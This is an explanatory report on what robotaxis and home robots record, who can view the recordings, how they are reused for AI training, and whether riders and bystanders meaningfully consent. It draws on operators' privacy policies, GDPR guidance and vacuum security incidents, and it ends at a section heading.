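# Cameras and microphones in robotaxis and home robots: what they record, how the recordings are used, and whether people consent

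## Who is being recorded, and what counts as consent?

A robotaxi is a driverless car for hire. A home robot is a mobile robot that works in a private home, such as a vacuum cleaner with a camera or a humanoid that folds laundry. These machines need cameras or similar sensors to find their way, and many also have microphones. The companies that run them keep some of the recordings. Support staff look at them when a passenger has a problem, engineers use them to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, and police officers obtain them with warrants. Customers can read about some of this in a privacy policy, but many of the people recorded are not customers and have never seen one.

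### One trip and one day

Suppose a woman books a Waymo to take herself and a friend to a restaurant. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company under Google's parent, Alphabet, says in the privacy policy it last updated on 25 August that it records video inside the vehicle during trips, so the footage shows both passengers. It records audio only during voice calls with Rider Support, the staff who help passengers, or when a rider turns the microphones on. If the woman calls Rider Support about a door that will not close, the recording may also include what her friend says during the call. The outside cameras record pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, and Waymo acknowledges that this footage may include faces and licence plates. The woman accepted Waymo's terms when she opened her account, but her friend and the people outside did not.

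*For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes NEO, a humanoid robot made by 1X. Suppose a family owns one. It unloads the dishwasher while two children eat breakfast. A cleaner arrives at ten, and a neighbour stops in for coffee. In the afternoon the robot can't manage the laundry, so a remote 1X operator takes control and sees the living room through its cameras, a practice called teleoperation. The Jerusalem Post reported that 1X expected remote operators to do most of the work at first. The owner decides in an app when an operator may take over, and can mark areas as off limits or have the app blur people's figures. Only the owner controls these settings, so the cleaner would have to ask.

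The people in these two scenes have agreed to different things. An account holder accepted the terms and booked the ride or set up the robot. A bystander is anyone else in the recording, such as the friend, the cleaner, the neighbour or the cyclist. Children need separate treatment because an adult normally decides for them, and because even a child who is told about the camera may not understand the consequences. Small children ride as passengers, since parents must bring their own car seats, according to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*. In the Phoenix and Nashville areas, Waymo also lets 13- to 17-year-olds ride alone on a teen account. It may share the trip details with the parent who invited them, so a teenager can be an account holder and still have little say over who sees the data.

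An account holder doesn't always protect the other people a device records, and some bystanders need protection from the account holder. Smart-home research has found that the person with more authority in a household often manages the devices for the rest and can use them to monitor the others. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) traces this pattern through earlier studies. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), which combines a literature review with expert focus groups, lists domestic abusers among those who might misuse a robot at home.

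### What the recordings are for

The most basic purpose of the sensors is to run the service. A robotaxi has to detect a cyclist to steer around them, and a robot needs some view of a cup to pick it up. Live support is a separate purpose because it involves a person. Staff may also review a recording after a crash or complaint to find out what happened. Companies also use footage to enforce their rules. Motor1's *How Do They Know?* describes customers who got a call after trying to fit a fifth person into a Waymo, and reports that support staff can review the video and sometimes end the trip.

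Riders tend to fear that cabin footage will be used for advertising. In 2025 Waymo told PYMNTS that it used data from its cabin cameras to train models, among other purposes, and had no plans to use it for targeted advertisements. Its current policy does allow it to personalise advertisements with riders' information, though the part for Europe lists trip and account details for that purpose and no camera footage. Police may also use the footage. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Waymo disabled a car in San Mateo, California, and called officers about two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. A police spokesperson said that possible charges would depend on the video from inside the car.

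One clip can serve nearly all of these purposes. If the friend in the restaurant trip spills a drink, the company may use the same clip to send the car for cleaning, settle a dispute over the bill and train a model to recognise spills. Using data for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting it is called repurposing, and most of the disagreement about robotaxis and home robots is about repurposing for AI training.

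A model that drives a car or spots a forgotten bag consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which turn an input such as a video frame into an output such as "bag on the back seat". To train the model, engineers collect many frames, and workers often label each one with the right answer. A program runs the frames through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. A home robot can learn from teleoperation in a similar way, with the camera images as the input and the operator's movements as the right answers.

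Training adjusts a model's parameters to the footage without storing the clips as files, but models sometimes memorise parts of what they trained on. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoid robots, therefore proposes as a target that nobody should be able to reconstruct particular people or scenes from a model update. Deleting a clip after training does not reverse its effect on the model. To be certain of removing that effect, the company would have to retrain the model without the clip.

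### What makes agreement real

European law defines consent in detail, and its definition is a useful standard even where that law does not apply. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a person consents only by saying or doing something that clearly signals agreement, and the agreement must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains these requirements in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

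To give informed consent, a person has to know beforehand who is collecting the data, what kind of data it is, what it is for, and that they can change their mind. Riders do not always know all of this. In the interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one participant believed the cabin camera was there for calls and so "doesn't record anything". Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at the MIT Sloan School of Management, told Neuman that it is unclear how much passengers are reminded of the monitoring when they get in, and that most likely nobody fully explains to them how the company will use the data.

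Consent must also be specific. A company with several purposes should ask about each one separately, and the EDPB's more recent summary, *Consent under GDPR* (2026), rejects "improving user experience" as too vague. This matters for training, which companies usually describe as improvement. *Humanoid Factors* likewise says that a humanoid developer who wants to reuse household recordings to improve a model should have explicit consent for that reuse.

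Freely given consent requires a real option to refuse. The EDPB gives the example of a photo-editing app that will not work unless users accept location tracking for advertising. Their consent is not free, because editing a photo requires neither. One robotaxi rider in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* similarly said of in-cabin recording, "I cannot realistically opt out". The EDPB also doubts that employees can freely agree to cameras at work, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* describes domestic workers who know about the monitoring but feel unable to object. Employees can sometimes consent freely. In another EDPB example, a film crew shoots in an office, and anyone who prefers not to appear gets an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day. Similarly, a family could keep its robot switched off while the cleaner works.

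A person must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and the company must then stop the processing that relied on it. This is fairly simple for a live video feed but much harder for a trained model, because a clip already used in training still affects the model after the company stops using it.

Finally, consent has to come from the person whose data is recorded, or from someone entitled to decide for them. A JD Supra summary of the EDPB's draft guidance on connected vehicles notes that consent may be hard to obtain from drivers and passengers who have no relation to the vehicle's owner, and Mondaq's *Processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* adds that often only the driver or owner receives the required information. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) observes that consent in care homes is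 rarely a one-time event, since residents' cognition changes, staff rotate and relatives visit. A person who agreed at first may not be able to consent months later.

### Notice, opt-out and legitimate interests

Companies also justify recording in ways that people often mistake for consent. One is notice, which gives people information without asking them to agree. In *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026), the EDPB recommends standard dashboard icons that alert drivers and passengers when location or audio recording is active. These icons are far more useful to passengers than a policy on a website, but a passenger who sees one has still not agreed to be recorded. Getting into the car isn't enough either, because the EDPB accepts a physical gesture as consent only when it clearly signals agreement to a particular request, and getting in shows only that a person wants a ride.

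An opt-in requires a person to agree before a recording is used, while an opt-out treats silence as permission until the person objects. The EDPB does not accept silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity as consent. An opt-out is still useful, especially if it is easy to find, but it does little for bystanders when the setting is in an app they do not have.

The third route, legitimate interests, is a ground in European law for using data without consent. The company makes the initial judgment, weighing its own interests against those of the people concerned, and may go ahead if theirs do not outweigh its own. Waymo relies on this ground widely. It tells people in Europe that, for research and product development with data from its cameras and microphones, it will ask for consent where the law requires it and otherwise proceed on its legitimate interests. Consent is only one of six lawful bases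 under the GDPR, so a use can be lawful even if nobody in the footage agreed to it.

### Where consent runs out

Some philosophers and privacy scholars think consent is the wrong place to start. The best-known alternative comes from Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, rather than as secrecy. For example, a patient who tells a doctor something they would not tell their employer loses no privacy unless the doctor passes it on to the employer.

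In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum breaks each norm about the flow of information into five parts: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it is sent, which she calls the transmission principle. Consent is one of many transmission principles, along with confidentiality, legal compulsion and reciprocity.

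Defenders of robotaxi cameras often compare them to a taxi driver watching the back seat in the mirror. The security expert Bruce Schneier made the same comparison to Neuman. Under the scheme, the subject and the kind of information are much the same in both cases, but the recipient differs because a company holds the images and can show them to its staff, its contractors or the police. The transmission principle differs too, because a passenger can see a driver looking, and the driver's glance leaves no recording. Nissenbaum makes the same point about video cameras in public places, where people can no longer see who is watching them. Still, one rider in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* found the cameras less intrusive than a person sitting in front, while doubting that anyone's privacy was truly protected.

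Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms but accepts that departures from them can be justified. She judges a new flow of information by asking whose interests it serves, how it affects values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it helps or harms the purposes of the setting. She objects that companies treat consent as a procedure in which they notify people, let them accept or leave, and count privacy as respected whatever the practice is. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), she argued that clearer policies would not fix this, because this approach depends on people being able to understand everything relevant when they click.

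One objection to Nissenbaum's account is that norms are often disputed, especially where technology is changing quickly. Robotaxi services date only from 2018, and few people have settled expectations about a humanoid robot in the kitchen. Nissenbaum concedes that entrenched norms may reflect the preferences of the powerful. She also holds that an analyst can map a new flow of information and judge it by interests, values and purposes without comparing it to an older practice. Her account has a more specific gap when recordings are used for training. When a company moves a clip from its support archive to its training set, the subject, the recipient and the kind of information may all stay the same while only the use changes. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a sixth part of the account, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded.

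*Is it always watching?* (2025) reports interviews with 19 potential users of home robots in the United States, all of whom already used smart-home devices and AI chatbots. Their worries varied widely with what the robot was doing, which suggests that people judge recording by its setting. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common any one worry is, but they are evidence against treating a single yes at set-up as consent to everything a household robot records.

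People really do agree to some uses of the footage, as when a rider chooses to turn on a microphone. Other uses are necessary, because the service could not run without them or the law requires them. Necessity is a narrow justification. A robot may have to film the kitchen to cross it, but that doesn't mean the company has to keep the footage. Uses that are neither agreed to nor necessary need some other defence, which the company owes to the friend in the back seat and the cleaner in the kitchen.

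## What do robotaxis record inside the car?

Waymo films the woman and her friend throughout their ride to the restaurant, and its privacy policy gives neither of them a way to turn the cameras off. The choices listed near the top of the policy cover account details, phone location, browser cookies and deleting the account, but not cabin footage, meaning the video and any audio that a robotaxi company records inside the vehicle.

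Waymo's terms matter most because of its size. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that Waymo was providing about 500,000 trips a week across 11 cities in August. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had carried nearly 1 million riders in total.

### Waymo's cameras and microphones

In June 2024 Waymo told riders on a help page that it might use the inside cameras to check that cars were clean, find lost items, help in an emergency, see whether passengers followed the rules, and improve its products and services. By 2026, according to Motor1, the list also included safety and security. To check that a car is clean for the next rider, the cameras must work for at least a short time after the previous rider leaves. Waymo's policy mentions only recording "during trips" and doesn't explain whether the company keeps images taken between trips.

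The rule for sound is narrower, because it covers only support calls and microphones that a rider has turned on. But Waymo can also start a call. It told ATXtoday, a local news site in Austin, that after a collision support staff would call into the car "pretty much immediately" to ask whether the riders were all right. The front window would also roll down so that a police officer or the other driver could speak to the agent. Waymo could record that whole conversation under this rule, including the voice of a driver who has never used the service.

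Support staff also call for less urgent reasons. InsideEVs' *‘There Are 29 Cameras Inside And Outside The Car’* describes five friends who squeezed into a Waymo on Halloween. A support agent told them over the car's speakers that one of them had to get out.

Waymo made a stricter promise about sound on its help page in 2024, when it wrote that the inside microphones were "never active unless Support is called during a ride". Since then it has added an option for riders to turn the microphones on, and it now promises not to record, rather than promising that the microphones are inactive outside support calls. A microphone can be on without anyone keeping the sound, for instance while software waits for a spoken command. Nothing suggests that Waymo does this without the rider's choice, and Motor1 reports that the company denies listening in on conversations. But the older promise was easier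 to hold Waymo to, because any sign of a live microphone outside a support call would have broken it. The current policy doesn't cover what the microphones do once a rider turns them on, or whether a fellow passenger has any say.

Microphones on the outside of the car listen for police and emergency sirens. Waymo says it has technical and procedural safeguards to limit how much human speech these microphones collect, but it doesn't describe the safeguards. The speech most likely to be collected is probably that of someone talking beside a stopped car. Waymo mentioned the siren system on the 2024 help page, but as of March 2026 it still hadn't included outside microphones in the policy's entry on cameras and microphones. The August version added them to that entry, along with the promise to limit speech collection, so riders can now find both where they would look to learn about recording.

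Waymo also denies using facial recognition or other biometric technology to identify passengers, Motor1 reports. This makes little difference to the woman who booked the ride, because most riders need a Google account to request a trip, and Waymo gets their name, email address and profile picture from it. The denial matters more for her friend, whom Waymo has no other obvious way to identify. It doesn't rule out software that counts people or detects what they are doing without identifying them. In the San Mateo case, police said that Waymo's systems had detected the teenagers' behaviour, according to Neuman.

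### The 29 cameras

News reports often mention that a Waymo has 29 cameras, but they differ on where those cameras point. The support agent in the Halloween call told the five friends that there were 29 "inside and outside the car". But InsideEVs also cites Waymo's description of its fifth-generation driving system, in which the 29 cameras give the car a 360-degree view of its surroundings. Neuman quotes Waymo's website as saying that up to 29 cameras provide an all-around view and work in daylight and low light. Waymo gave ATXtoday the number when discussing hit-and-run drivers, who are also outside the car.

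The technical descriptions are better evidence than the agent's remark, because Waymo wrote them to explain the hardware, while the agent was trying to get one of five people out of a car. The 29 cameras are therefore very probably the ones the car uses to drive, and the cabin cameras are extra. Waymo doesn't give the number of cabin cameras in its policy or on the 2024 help page. The figure of 29 is for one generation of the system and may not hold for others. The total matters little to passengers, since one wide-angle camera can capture most of a cabin.

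### How long Waymo keeps the footage

Waymo gives no retention period in days or months. It keeps information linked to an account, such as the rider's name, email address and trip history, for as long as the account is active. It may keep "certain information" when the law requires it or for business purposes such as resolving disputes, conducting investigations, improving products, addressing safety concerns and preventing fraud. Waymo doesn't say which of these rules applies to cabin video.

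The policy does say that Waymo will not keep personal information for longer than is "reasonably necessary" for the purposes it describes. This limit works for purposes that end, such as settling a dispute over a cleaning fee. But product improvement has no natural end, so a company could reasonably claim to need a useful clip for as long as it is developing cars.

Riders can ask Waymo to delete their data, and residents of some US states have a right to deletion in some circumstances. For Europe and Canada, Waymo links to a form for people without an account, which a passenger riding with an account holder could use. But Waymo warns people in Europe that it may limit a request if fulfilling it would reveal personal data about someone else. A video of a shared ride nearly always shows someone else, and Waymo doesn't explain whether it would blur that person, refuse the request or do something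 in between.

### Who can look at it

The staff most likely to see a passenger work in Rider Support. Remote assistants advise the car when it can't resolve a situation, such as how to get around an obstacle, but they don't drive it.

According to the California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), an analysis written for a hearing on 7 April, Waymo revealed at a federal Senate hearing that about 70 of these assistants were working at any given time. About half were in two cities in the Philippines, and the others were in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo had roughly 3,000 vehicles, so there was about one assistant on duty for every 40 cars. More than 70 people must do this work, because the service runs in shifts, and the figure doesn't include Rider Support.

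The committee lists checking for objects left inside the vehicle among the tasks that remote assistants may do, and an assistant can hardly do that without seeing the cabin. It gives this as an example of remote assistance in California generally and does not say that Waymo's staff in the Philippines do it. If they do, images from inside a car in San Francisco reach workers there. The committee reports concerns that the overseas staff may not know California's road rules and that distance may slow the connection, but none about cabin images. The bill before the committee would require remote assistants for cars in California to work in the United States.

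Contractors may also see footage. Waymo discloses personal information to service providers, some of which help it "analyze and improve" its services. They must follow Waymo's instructions and keep the information confidential. Waymo doesn't name these companies or specify which ones handle video, but its wording is broad enough to cover a firm whose workers label video from the cabin.

Riders need a Google account to book, but Waymo says it does not give Google personal information for Google's own use unless the rider consents or one of the policy's general grounds for disclosure applies. Google may still handle the information as a supplier to Waymo. Waymo's list of what an employer may receive when it pays for a ride includes the rider's identity and the ride's time, price, and start and end points, but not video.

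### Whether anyone watches live

In its privacy policy, Waymo describes recording but does not mention live viewing of the cabin. According to the California Senate Committee on Transportation, Waymo says its remote assistants do not passively monitor the cars and respond only when a vehicle is in an "ambiguous situation".

That is believable given the number of trips. Half a million trips a week is about 3,000 an hour on average. If a trip lasts 20 minutes, roughly 1,000 are under way at any moment, and 70 assistants could not watch them all while also answering the cars' questions. Waymo's statement is about remote assistants, so what Rider Support does remains unclear.

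Other evidence shows that someone or something does look into the cabin during trips. A 2025 article on thevergetoday about a draft setting for opting out of model training says that Waymo used live feeds to track lost property, monitor cleanliness and make sure customers followed the rules. The Halloween call came while the five friends were still in the car. In San Mateo, a police spokesperson told Neuman that the department had received a call about a gun fired from a moving vehicle, and that the occupants "were described as being possibly 'intoxicated'", which suggests that a person had looked at the teenagers before the police arrived.

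Most likely, software screens the video and alerts a staff member, who then opens the feed. This fits both Waymo's denial of passive monitoring and the speed of these interventions, but Waymo doesn't describe the process in its policy. Nor does it say there whether staff can open a feed without an alert, whether it logs each viewing, or whether anything in the car shows passengers that a person is watching.

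### Zoox and Tesla

Zoox is more open about live viewing. Its *Rider Manual* (2025) tells riders that support staff monitor their "behavior, needs, and safety via live audio/video feeds, as needed". The manual also says that the in-vehicle camera records at all times and that the company records all calls and text messages with support staff. Unlike Waymo's sound recording, Zoox's live audio isn't limited to calls or to times when the rider chooses it, and Zoox decides when monitoring is needed.

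Axios reports that cameras inside Zoox's robotaxis automatically check whether the vehicle is clean before the next rider gets in, and that the system alerts riders who leave a phone or a coffee behind. Each seat also has a weight sensor, and if a rider unbuckles during a trip, Zoox's staff receive an alert and remind the rider to buckle up.

Tesla, by contrast, keeps the cabin camera and microphone off "until needed", according to its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*. During a ride, Tesla uses the camera to detect occupancy, and also when a rider asks for support or an operator has to help in an emergency. Occupancy detection is routine, so the camera is probably on for at least part of an uneventful trip. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), published on 4 September for the company's two-seat car, says the camera helps track occupancy and tells riders not to cover it. After the ride, Tesla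 uses the camera to check for dirt and lost property.

A Tesla's touchscreen shows riders a green symbol when the cabin camera is active and an orange one when the microphone is in use. The symbols resemble the dashboard icons that European regulators recommend for connected vehicles, and a friend riding along can see them as well as the account holder. The green symbol doesn't show whether the camera is counting passengers or a support agent is looking through it.

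Tesla asks riders to opt in before it uses cabin camera analytics, which can include short video clips or images, to improve the service. It says it does not link this data to the rider's account. Sound has a separate opt-in, and a rider who accepts it takes on the responsibility "to confirm consent of occupants". In its invite-only early-access programme, Tesla automatically collects both kinds of data from riders and their guests to support testing and development. Tesla calls this practice temporary and doesn't mention it in the Cybercab guide.

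Tesla's two documents are hard to reconcile on sound. In the notice, Tesla says that the car processes the sounds of safety events locally, and that the system cannot save them or send them to Tesla unless the rider opts in. But Tesla also says there that the microphone may transmit audio when necessary to provide help in a safety event. In the Cybercab guide, Tesla adds that it links this audio to the rider's account, and that a support operator may review "a short recording surrounding the event". Since such a recording has to include some of what came before the event, the car probably always holds a short stretch of sound or video and overwrites it if nothing happens, although Tesla doesn't describe such a mechanism.

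After a collision or airbag deployment, or when a rider uses the emergency stop, Tesla also captures clips of up to 30 seconds and links them to the rider's account. It describes these clips in a passage about the car's driving cameras and doesn't say whether they include the cabin.

### The operators compared

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, set out its terms briefly in *Cameras inside the car for safety and support*. It told riders that the car had three wide-angle cameras on the ceiling, that staff could see live video during support calls, and that the company recorded audio only during those calls. Cruise limited its use of video to support, safety, maintenance, security, operations and legal requirements. The list did not include product improvement, though a company could interpret "operations" fairly broadly.

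According to the *Vehicle User Privacy* page of Motional, another self-driving car company, its audio may include conversations in or near its vehicles, and it may use that audio for the same purposes as in-vehicle video, including product improvement.

The table also covers two Chinese operators, Pony.ai and Apollo Go, which is the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) describes Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan. "Not stated" means the company's document does not address the point. "Policy not found" means a search found no privacy policy for the service, which is not evidence about what the company records.

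| Operator | Cabin cameras | Audio | Live access by staff | Retention | Training or product improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Record during trips; number not stated | Recorded on support calls or when the rider turns microphones on | Not stated in the policy; news reports describe it | No number; as long as "reasonably necessary" | Product improvement, yes; the policy doesn't name training, but Waymo confirmed it to PYMNTS in 2025 |
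| Zoox | Record at all times; number not stated | Support calls recorded; staff can also listen live | Yes, "as needed" | Not stated in the manual; policy not found | Not stated in the manual; policy not found |
| Tesla | One in the Cybercab; off "until needed" | Sent to Tesla on support calls and in safety events | Yes, on support calls and in emergencies | No number; "the shortest period possible" | Only if the rider opts in; automatic for early-access riders |
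| Baidu Apollo Go | Policy not found | Policy not found | Policy not found | Policy not found | Policy not found |
| Pony.ai | Policy not found | Policy not found | Policy not found | Policy not found | Policy not found |
| Cruise (no longer operating) | Three, on the ceiling | Recorded on support calls only | Yes, during support calls | "Short periods" ordinarily; longer for disputes and legal duties | Not among the listed uses |

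No operator in the table gives a retention period in days, and Cruise's "short periods" came closest. If operators gave a number, passengers would know when staff can no longer look at a recording and how long they had to request it themselves, for example to contest a cleaning fee or show what happened in a crash.

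## What do home robots record, and who watches?

A robotaxi films a passenger only until the trip ends, while a home robot stays with the people it films and moves from room to room. The home robot also sends some of what it records to the maker's servers, and sometimes a staff member watches live.

### Why the robot has cameras

A robot vacuum has to work out where it is and avoid whatever is on the floor. It can do much of this with lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser light. The security company Malwarebytes (2026) says in *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* that many vacuums navigate effectively with lidar and no camera. A camera mainly helps the software tell obstacles apart, so the robot cleans right up to a chair leg but keeps away from a cable. Some models also have microphones for voice control, according to Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot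 vacuums get hacked*.

A humanoid depends on its cameras far more, because it has to judge how far away an object is and grasp it. On the product page for *NEO*, 1X lists two cameras with fisheye lenses, four microphones, and Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G connections. Software can calculate depth from the slight differences between the two cameras' images. Each image has 8.85 million pixels, a little more than a 4K television shows, although the wide lens spreads them over a large part of the room. The microphones can concentrate on sound from one direction, which helps the robot hear a request across a noisy kitchen and would also help it pick up a conversation. 1X advertises a memory feature that retains information to personalise the robot, but doesn't say on the page whether that information stays inside NEO.

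### What leaves the house

Home robots can do most of their image processing onboard. A vacuum has to avoid a shoe without waiting for a distant server. AiNews reports in *1X’s NEO Home Robot Launches* that 1X runs NEO's main AI model on a computer inside the robot.

Data leaves the house largely because owners expect to check on a vacuum from work through its app. Unless they have set up a private connection to their home network, the information has to pass through the maker's servers. The best evidence of what a vacuum uploads comes from a security flaw in the Romo, a vacuum made by the drone company DJI, which let an outsider read the robots' messages in February 2026. In *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a reporter for The Verge describes watching thousands of Romos send a message every three seconds, including each robot's serial number, the rooms it was cleaning, the distance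 it had travelled and the obstacles it had met.

The Verge obtained an accurate floor plan of a colleague's home from DJI's servers. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, had reported at the European launch of DJI's Romo vacuum that it stored its room maps locally and not in the cloud. A promise of local storage doesn't mean that the map never leaves the house, because the robot can still send a copy whenever the app has to display it.

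Encryption promises also vary in what they cover. DJI says the Romo has always used TLS, the standard method for protecting data on its way to a server. The server then unscrambles the data, so anyone with enough access there can read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the robot and the owner's phone hold the keys, so the server can't read the data it passes along. Samsung promises end-to-end encryption for its Bespoke AI Steam vacuum. In December 2024 the vacuum became the first to receive a South Korean government-backed privacy certificate, after passing 71 checks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Obtains First Government Certification for Personal Data Protection*.

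Encryption doesn't limit what a company does with data it can read. In February 2025, the same newspaper reported in *Roborock's Information Security 'Gap'... Controversy Over Unauthorized Sharing with Affiliates* that critics in South Korea had accused Roborock, a Chinese robot vacuum maker, of sharing customers' information with affiliates without proper consent. The newspaper thought the competition or privacy regulator might review the company's terms.

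### When strangers got in

In May 2024, attackers took over at least three Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in Minnesota, Texas and California within a week, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. Daniel Swenson, a Minnesota lawyer, heard his vacuum make a noise like a broken-up radio signal. He opened the app and saw that a stranger was using the live camera feed and the remote control, as Australia's ABC News reported in *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024). An intruder who watched silently would have given him no reason to open the app, so three is a minimum.

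ABC also tested the same model. Its journalists silently photographed a consenting owner through the vacuum's camera from outside the building, as *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio* (Fell, 2024) describes. With help from Dennis Giese, a security researcher who had helped find the flaw, they connected over Bluetooth with an ordinary smartphone and could also access the microphone, according to PC Gamer. Bluetooth has a short range, so this method probably doesn't explain attacks in three states, but a neighbour could use it. Ecovacs promised an update for November 2024.

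The Ecovacs X2 also had a PIN to protect its video. Malwarebytes reports that only the app checked the PIN, not the server or the robot. An attacker who sent commands without using the app would therefore not have needed the PIN.

The Romo flaw exposed far more homes. Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, wanted to steer his new Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers. He then extracted his own token, a digital key that the servers check before giving an owner access to their robot's data.

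DJI's server sorted the robots' messages into topics that an app could subscribe to. It checked that Azdoufal had a valid key but not which topics the key entitled him to read, so he could subscribe to everyone's. In nine minutes his laptop catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages. When The Verge's reporter gave him the 14-digit serial number of a colleague's Romo, he could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80 percent of its battery left, and within minutes he could see the colleague's floor plan.

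Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, writes that Azdoufal could also tap into live cameras and turn on microphones. The evidence for this is weaker than for the floor plans. Azdoufal says he tested video and sound with a friend, and an IT executive in France told The Verge that he had watched his own Romo's feed before pairing the robot with the app. By the time of the demonstration, DJI had blocked access to the camera and microphone of the colleague's robot. DJI accepts that strangers could in theory have watched live video, but says nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". DJI doesn't describe those exceptions, which may be homes that a stranger looked into.

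DJI says it discovered the flaw itself in late January, which Azdoufal doubts. It released updates on 8 and 10 February and told The Verge that it had resolved the problem. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed the reporter thousands of robots still sending data. He also found he could view his own Romo's video without its PIN, and reported a more serious flaw that The Verge agreed not to describe. In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI later wrote that it had fully resolved the server problem and found no evidence of misuse, but it didn't mention the PIN flaw.

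DJI's use of TLS encryption did not protect the messages from Azdoufal, because he read them after the server had decrypted them. For the same reason, TLS does not stop a maker's own staff from seeing the data. DJI told The Verge that it stores data from European Romos on servers in the United States. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, replied that a server's location does not stop employees in China from accessing it. There is no evidence that any DJI employee watched a customer's home, but customers had only the company's internal rules to protect them. People whom a maker has authorised to see household pictures can also leak them, as happened with images from test versions of the Roomba vacuum.

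In September 2025 the Korea Consumer Agency and the Korea Internet & Security Agency published an assessment of six robot vacuums that found similar weaknesses in other brands. Outsiders could watch the camera feed of Dreame's X50 Ultra in real time and open its photo and video gallery, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Security flaws found in Ecovacs, Dreame robot vacuums*. Models from Narwal and Ecovacs didn't properly check who was requesting photos taken during cleaning, according to ChannelNews's *Robot Vacuums With Cameras Found Vulnerable to Hacking*. The tests showed what an attacker could do, so they are weaker evidence of harm than the Ecovacs hijackings.

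Samsung and LG, the two Korean makers, did best, and CyberShack's *Is your robovac camera spying?* dismissed the coverage as a "media beat-up" to promote Korean products. It is suspicious that a Korean agency ranked Korean brands first, but The Verge reports that a Roborock model also did fine. Roborock had led Korean robot vacuum sales for several years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung and LG bet on security features to wrest robot vacuum market*, so anyone designing the test to help Samsung and LG would have had good reason to fail it. Giese also reported a separate flaw in Dreame's app to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Malwarebytes says Dreame didn't answer CISA's queries.

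Security certification may rule out basic mistakes, but it doesn't prove that strangers can't reach the camera. The makers of the flawed vacuums had claimed to meet EN 303 645, a security standard for connected devices, according to Daum's *‘Top tier’ security?*. DJI listed its certification to the same standard among its credentials after the Romo incident.

### An operator in the living room

1X, unlike a vacuum maker, can't yet run its service without people looking through its NEO robot's cameras. It began taking orders in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned its first deliveries for 2026, mainly in the United States. Merritt reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when the Wall Street Journal tested it. In October 2026, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, still described NEO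 as on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. According to OODA Loop, 1X had not specified which tasks NEO would do alone at launch.

When the family's NEO needs an operator for the laundry, the owner first adds laundry to a list of tasks for 1X's operators and chooses a time, as Road to VR explains in *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. 1X calls this Expert Mode. Its product page describes the expert as someone who supervises NEO remotely and helps it learn, which makes the role sound less involved than it was in the Journal's test.

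When the time comes, NEO's owner has to approve the operator's connection. Lights around the robot's ears change colour to show that an operator is in control. AiNews gives the fullest account of these rules, but its author used ChatGPT to help research and draft the article, so the finer details deserve some caution. The Jerusalem Post also reported the approval rule.

The operator, at 1X's headquarters in California, sees and hears through NEO, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. To find the laundry basket, the operator has to see the room around it, which may include the post on the table, the medicine on the shelf and anyone who walks past. The operator picks up the clothes by moving their own arms and hands, or handheld controls, and the robot copies the movement. AiNews reports that the owner can end the session at any time.

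According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, 1X promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear, whereas The Jerusalem Post wrote of blurring figures. The difference matters because someone who knows a visitor can recognize them by their clothes, build and movements, even with their face hidden. Software also needs the clear image to find a person before it can blur them. If this happens inside NEO, 1X never receives that image, but if it happens on 1X's servers, the company does and only the operator doesn't. 1X doesn't explain on its product page or in its privacy policy where the blurring takes place.

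Accounts of NEO's no-go zones differ in a similar way. The Robot Report describes them as parts of the home where the robot will never go, while Ynetnews describes them as rooms, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, that it can't enter under remote control. If Ynetnews is right, NEO could still go into a bedroom on its own with its cameras running.

### What 1X keeps

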